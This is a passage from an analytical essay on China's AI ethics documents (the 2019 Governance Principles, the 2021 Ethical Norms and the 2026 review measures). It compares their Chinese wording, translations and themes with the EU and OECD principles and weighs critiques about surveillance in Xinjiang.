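The authorities can waive the expert review if a project already needs registration or approval under other AI rules that include ethical requirements.

English accounts of these measures also need checking. Geopolitechs says in its summary that all companies engaged in AI development must establish ethics committees, but Article 9 of the measures ties this duty to Article 4 of the 2023 rules, which is narrower. CSET's translations add to the confusion. In its English, the 2023 rules require a committee from organisations that work on AI "and" do sensitive research, but the 2022 policy has "or", which would include every organisation working on AI. Geopolitechs also lists "approval after modification" among the possible decisions, but the Chinese, 修改后再审, means that the applicant has to revise the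 project and go through review again.

The measures are binding, but SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), by a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that they have no penalty structure of their own. Article 32 instead refers violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. It is therefore hard to predict from the text how severely the authorities will punish a missed review.

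The 2026 measures do not cite the Ethical Norms. Article 1 gives the science and technology progress law, the 2022 policy and the 2023 rules as their basis. The industry ministry's science and technology department also omits the Ethical Norms from its account of the background in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). The measures shorten the name of the 2023 rules to "Ethics Measures" (伦理办法), which a reader could mistake for the Ethical Norms (伦理规范).

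Some of the wording does match. Article 1 of each document aims to promote "fairness, justice, harmony and *anquan*" (公平、公正、和谐、安全), in the same order. Of the seven principles in Article 3 of the measures, the first five correspond to those in the 2022 policy, and the other two, on privacy (保护隐私安全) and controllability (确保可控可信), are identical to headings in the Ethical Norms.

The privacy principle was a late addition. The August 2025 draft, available as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), does not list it. That draft instead lists "strengthening accountability", which is also a heading in CSET's version of the Ethical Norms. The drafters probably knew the committee's text, though such phrases are common enough in Chinese policy documents that they could have come from elsewhere.

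China has only begun to put the measures into practice. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). In August a vice-minister, Xin Guobin, said work to organise ethics reviews was under way in several cities (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

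The committee's language also appears in ethics principles published on 19 May 2026 by yet another body, National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards. The drafters of these *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek, according to *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026).

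SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) lists the guidelines' nine principles. The first seven follow the list in the April measures, in the same order. The other two, on agile governance and shared benefits, resemble principles VIII and III of the 2019 text. Under the guidelines, service providers should also guarantee users a right to opt out, much as in the Ethical Norms. The guidelines are a voluntary reference document that "does not create new rules" (SESEC, *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, 2026), so a company that needs to know its legal duties should start with the April measures.

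## Comparing the two documents with Western principles

DigiChina did not compare the Governance Principles with Western texts. Its introduction to the translation, on the New America page, mentions only the Beijing AI Principles and the draft Joint Pledge, both of which are Chinese.

DigiChina's other essays contain little comparison with Western principles. Its second special report on AI policy is subtitled "Ethics, Governance, and Strategy", but the two essays it lists there are about automation in the workforce and technological self-reliance. The closest thing to a comparison is in the *Online Symposium* on Chinese thinking about AI security, and it concerns who takes part in the debate. The EU had opened a forum, the AI Alliance, where anyone could comment on the work of its AI expert group. One contributor wrote that China lacked "true NGOs" that could join such discussions, so the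 government would always be involved.

A comparison of the principles themselves has to come from other scholars or from the texts.

### Two Western texts from the same spring

Two documents make good comparisons because they appeared within weeks of the Governance Principles, cover AI in general and are non-binding. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May. The EU guidelines are the closer match because appointed experts wrote them for a government body, much as the committee wrote the Governance Principles. The OECD principles have more political weight because governments adopted them. "Western" is a loose label for the OECD text, since the organisation's members include Japan, South Korea and Mexico.

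China had already accepted much of the OECD text. It is not an OECD member, but MERICS points out that it signed the G20's AI principles, which draw on the OECD's. G20 ministers adopted the G20 principles on 9 June 2019, eight days before the Governance Principles came out. They include the OECD's call to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The committee doesn't mention democracy in either of its documents. Those documents are therefore not the whole Chinese position, which also includes this non-binding promise by the Chinese government to other governments.

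### Counting themes

The best-known large comparison is *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020). They coded 36 documents from governments, companies, civil society and other groups by hand, and sorted the resulting 47 principles into eight themes. The sample includes the Governance Principles but not the Ethical Norms, which came out after the study.

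All four texts can be coded with the same themes. The percentages in the table are the Harvard study's figures for its 36 documents. The coding of the Chinese texts is based on the Chinese wording and is not Harvard's.

| Theme | Governance Principles | Ethical Norms | EU guidelines | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (97%) | IV | Art. 3(3) | Privacy and data governance | Part of human-centred values |
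| Accountability (97%) | VI | Arts. 3(5), 17 | Accountability | Accountability |
| Safety and security (81%) | V | Arts. 3(3), 8, 12 | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety |
| Transparency and explainability (94%) | V, VI | Arts. 12, 16 | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Fairness and non-discrimination (100%) | II, III | Arts. 3(2), 13 | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centred values and fairness |
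| Human control of technology (69%) | V (doubtful) | Arts. 3(4), 16, 19 | Human agency and oversight | "Human determination", under human-centred values |
| Professional responsibility (78%) | VI, VII, VIII | Arts. 3(6), 10, 11 | Stakeholder participation, under fairness | Multi-stakeholder work, in the advice to governments |
| Promotion of human values (69%) | I, III | Art. 3(1) | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

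The Ethical Norms cover all eight themes, and the Governance Principles cover at least seven. Coders might disagree about whether principle V covers the eighth, human control, because it does not specify who has control.

By this measure the four texts look very similar, but the themes are so broad that most general codes of AI ethics will match nearly all of them. Fjeld and colleagues also warn that their categories came mainly from American and European documents and fit some of the others badly. The method is much better at finding Western concerns in a Chinese text than at finding Chinese concerns that the Western texts lack.

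### Human rights and the right to opt out

The Harvard study found a reference to human rights in 23 of its 36 documents (64%). It appears to have used the China Daily version of the Governance Principles, because it calls the committee the "National Governance Committee". The choice of translation hardly affects this count, since both English versions have "respecting human rights". A coder working from the Chinese would have to decide whether *quanyi*, "rights and interests", counted as a reference to human rights. If the study included the Governance Principles among the 23 and a stricter coder did not, the figure would fall to 61%.

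So the total is reliable, but a claim about China based only on this entry is not. The sample includes a second Chinese government document, the 2018 white paper on AI standardisation. In the DigiChina translation, first published by New America, the white paper's principle of human interests "reflects respect for human rights". That phrase would need to be checked separately against the Chinese.

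A bigger problem is that the 64% includes passing mentions of human rights. Only five of the 36 documents used human rights as the framework for the whole text. The EU experts derive their ethical principles from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and charter. The committee mentions human rights in one phrase in its 2019 document and another in its 2021 document.

The study also found a right to opt out of automated decisions in only three documents, or 8%. The Ethical Norms would have been a fourth, because they include rights to refuse an AI service and to withdraw from it. On this point they go further than most of the Western codes in the sample.

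That doesn't mean Chinese users had more protection, because a count of ethics codes leaves out laws. EU law had given people a right against certain fully automated decisions since 2018, so there was less need to put one in a European ethics code. China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed a month before the Ethical Norms, also lets people refuse decisions that are made solely by automated means and have a major effect on them. The right in the Norms is broader, because it covers AI services in general, but the one in the law is enforceable.

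### What the themes leave out

Harmony is the clearest omission, with no equivalent in the EU guidelines or the OECD principles. The first of the Governance Principles is headed "Harmony and friendliness", and the committee again calls for harmony between humans and machines in Article 3(1) of the Ethical Norms. A coder using the Harvard scheme would probably file it under human values, where it would look the same as a European sentence about well-being.

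In Article 3(1), the committee also tells everyone to put the public interest first. The Western texts are concerned with the public good too, but the EU experts say that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may trade them off against other goals. The committee asks for respect for human rights in the same paragraph but sets no such limit. This may be the most important difference of substance between the texts, and it is in the Chinese as well as the English.

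A coder looking for international cooperation would find it in Principle VII of the Governance Principles. But the principle includes a condition about respecting each country's practices, which changes its meaning because a government could use the condition to reject outside criticism of its own practices. The G20 text has no such condition in its passage on human rights.

The EU experts list uses of AI that worry them, including tracking individuals and government scoring of citizens. The committee prohibits misuse in general terms and mentions neither. Both address advanced AI. The committee asks for research into its risks, and the EU guidelines mention artificial general intelligence as a possible long-term concern, while adding that many people think it unrealistic.

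### How MERICS reads the wording

MERICS published its analysis on 24 June 2021, three months before the Ethical Norms came out, so it applies only to the 2019 text. The analysis makes three claims about terms that sound familiar to Europeans.

According to MERICS, the reference to "human rights" does not imply support for liberal democratic values. The Chinese text supports this, perhaps more than MERICS realised, because it does not contain the usual term for human rights. But the committee used that term in 2021 without China having become a liberal democracy, so its absence is not enough to prove the claim, which depends on the nature of China's political system.

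MERICS also takes "societal security" to mean stability, and to place collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, above individual freedom. The Chinese term, 社会安全, can mean ordinary public safety. Xi Jinping also included it in a 2014 list of eleven kinds of national security, which makes MERICS's reading plausible. However, political security is a separate item on that list, so the committee did not necessarily mean the protection of Party rule whenever it wrote about the security of society.

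The claim about harmony is the weakest. MERICS links the committee's phrase "human-machine harmony" to a passage on "public opinion guidance" in the 2017 plan, and suggests that the phrase "may indicate" an intention to prepare people for more monitoring through AI. Principle I does not mention monitoring or public opinion. The committee is part of the plan's programme, but its member Zeng Yi had a different source for the idea. MERICS itself reports that Zeng led the writing of a set of Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles that draw on Chinese philosophy.

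Chinese attitudes to privacy fit poorly with the idea that all such differences come from culture, with a Confucian China that values the group and a Europe that values the individual. In 2018 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, faced a strong backlash on social media after suggesting that people in China worried less about privacy and would readily give some of it up for an easier life. MERICS also cites a 2019 survey in which over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. In the same year a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its face scanners, and won.

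### Surveillance and the charge of hypocrisy

The most common objection to both documents is about how the Chinese state uses AI. In *AI Ethics*, a summary of the Ethical Norms written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kaushik (2021) found it "quite mystifying" that China had issued such a code. Kaushik pointed to facial recognition that tracks Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and emotion detection used on them in Xinjiang.

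MERICS reported that at least one million Muslims were in detention camps in Xinjiang at the time. AI played a large part in the surveillance there, though people still decided whom to designate as a terrorist. Video surveillance projects in several parts of China required software that could detect Uighurs. MERICS names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking minorities, and a Megvii executive, Yin Qi, sat on the committee that wrote the Governance Principles. Megvii had its own ethics committee, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined.

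This objection holds for the original Chinese as well as the translations. In principle II, the committee wants to eliminate bias and discrimination, including in the application of AI, and makes no exception for the police. Under Article 7 of the Ethical Norms, those who manage AI should protect people's privacy, freedom and dignity. Ethnic profiling by the state conflicts with both provisions.

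"Hypocrisy" may not be the right word. MERICS argues that Chinese leaders see no contradiction, because they rank national security and stability, as the highest collective goods, above privacy, transparency and individual rights. On this view, a government can protect most people from harmful AI and also use AI against a group it regards as a terrorist threat. MERICS sees the same reasoning in China's data laws, which restrict companies but leave the state almost free to use personal data for policing.

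This explains the leaders' behaviour better than it explains the committee's texts. The priority given to the public interest fits this explanation well, but Article 7 does not, because its purpose is to restrain officials. The committee may have wanted more restraint than the state was willing to accept. MERICS allows for this when it writes that "genuine concern for AI ethics" exists alongside mass surveillance. A charge of hypocrisy is therefore easier to support against the state than against the committee, although Megvii's membership of the committee is an awkward exception.

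Danit Gal, a technology adviser who wrote on the subject for Nesta, objected to a different idea, the "western misconception" that China has no real debate on AI ethics. Gal found that Chinese principles largely matched those elsewhere. Gal considered the use of AI in Chinese public services "unique in scope", but not most of the ethical problems it raised, and Nesta's essay singles out harmony as the exception. The table above supports Gal on the broad themes. But scope matters a good deal in surveillance, and similar principles do not answer Kaushik's objection.

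### Misunderstanding or disagreement

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that people often underestimate how much mistrust between cultures comes from misunderstandings rather than real disagreements. They added that countries can agree on practical measures without sharing the values behind them. The researchers were based in Cambridge and Beijing and included Zeng, so the paper is partly a committee member's own view of how foreigners should approach Chinese AI ethics.

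Kaushik's article calls the Ethical Norms badly drafted and objects to "grammatical gaffes", but at least some of the faults are in the English translation. In the translation, managers should "rush for quick success", but in Article 5 of the Chinese text the committee tells them not to (不急功近利). Kaushik also objects to the meaningless phrase "inclusiveness and inclusiveness". The Chinese has two different words, 普惠性 and 包容性, and the first means that the benefits should reach everyone. Kaushik's complaint that the code is full of ideals that are hard to put into practice is fairer and doesn't depend on the translation.

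Misunderstanding doesn't explain every disagreement, though. Better translations will not settle the dispute over Xinjiang, which is not about the meaning of a word, or remove the suspicion that countries also use AI ethics to compete. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) explains that under the 2017 plan, China aims to become a driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI. That gives the government a reason to publish principles that foreigners will recognise, although the EU has openly sought the same kind of influence.

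Later work has moved away from comparing lists. Zhu, of the University of Turku, noted in the journal *AI & Society* in 2022 that societies can advocate the same principles but prescribe very different methods. Zhu also complained that research on AI ethics neglected regions outside the West. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, judged the Chinese debate to be as intense as the Western one. The title comes from a saying of Confucius, and Di Toro draws on philosophy and academic writing as well as official documents. This wider range of sources is a useful correction to comparisons that treat two short texts by a single committee as representing everything Chinese authors think.

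The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a Chinese draft regulation contained similar principles on transparency and fairness, but that agencies under different kinds of oversight would probably apply them differently. This is the best reason for caution about the table, since two governments can both promise accountability when only one has courts and newspapers that can hold it to that promise.

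Both sides have since added binding rules, which are more revealing to compare. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. China's 2026 measures send individual projects to ethics review, part of what Geopolitechs calls an auditable "ethical compliance system". Anyone comparing these rules would have to ask who can stop a police force from using a system, which the committee left open in both of its documents.
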